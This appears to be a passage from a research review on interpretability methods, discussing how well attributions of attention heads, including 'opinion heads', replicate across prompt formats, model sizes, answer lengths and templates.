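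Replication across formats therefore tests whether an attribution depends on the labels or layout, which resampling prompts in one format can't do. It doesn't catch errors that the method makes in every format, such as overlooking a head with a good backup. Disabling the opinion heads was a useful second test because it didn't rely on copied activations. The experiments show that the same heads matter across formats, but they don't show that the heads send the same signal. To test that, the researchers could take the heads' outputs from free-form questions and insert them into multiple-choice questions with the same opinion.

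Eight shared heads out of ten give a Jaccard index of 8/12 = 0.67, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest. Their threshold is for prompts resampled within a single format, so a somewhat lower figure across formats is unsurprising. Comparing two halves of the multiple-choice questions would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the format.

### Small models, short answers and few templates

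Much of this evidence comes from models that are small even among open ones. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects for every connection only in GPT-2 small, because doing so takes so much computation. Their circuits varied more in the 1-billion-parameter Llama models, so results from GPT-2 may make the methods look more stable than they are in larger models. The opinion heads come from an 8-billion-parameter model. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the same signal was spread over more heads, so a list of the top ten is less informative for those models.

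The tasks are also short, and most experiments measure the logits for one name, verb, year or letter. Even the free-form trivia test, which used factual questions, compared only the first tokens of the correct and wrong answers. In a long answer, such as one with written reasoning steps, a format can also influence later words through the text already written. An attribution based on the first token could miss most of that influence.

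Few studies use enough templates to show how widely their results apply. Wong and colleagues tested a single multiple-choice template, and Opiełka and colleagues compared three broad formats. Testing a thousand questions in one template can give a precise estimate for that template but can't show whether the model uses the same components for others. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure this kind of generality, partly because doing so may require carefully written new examples.
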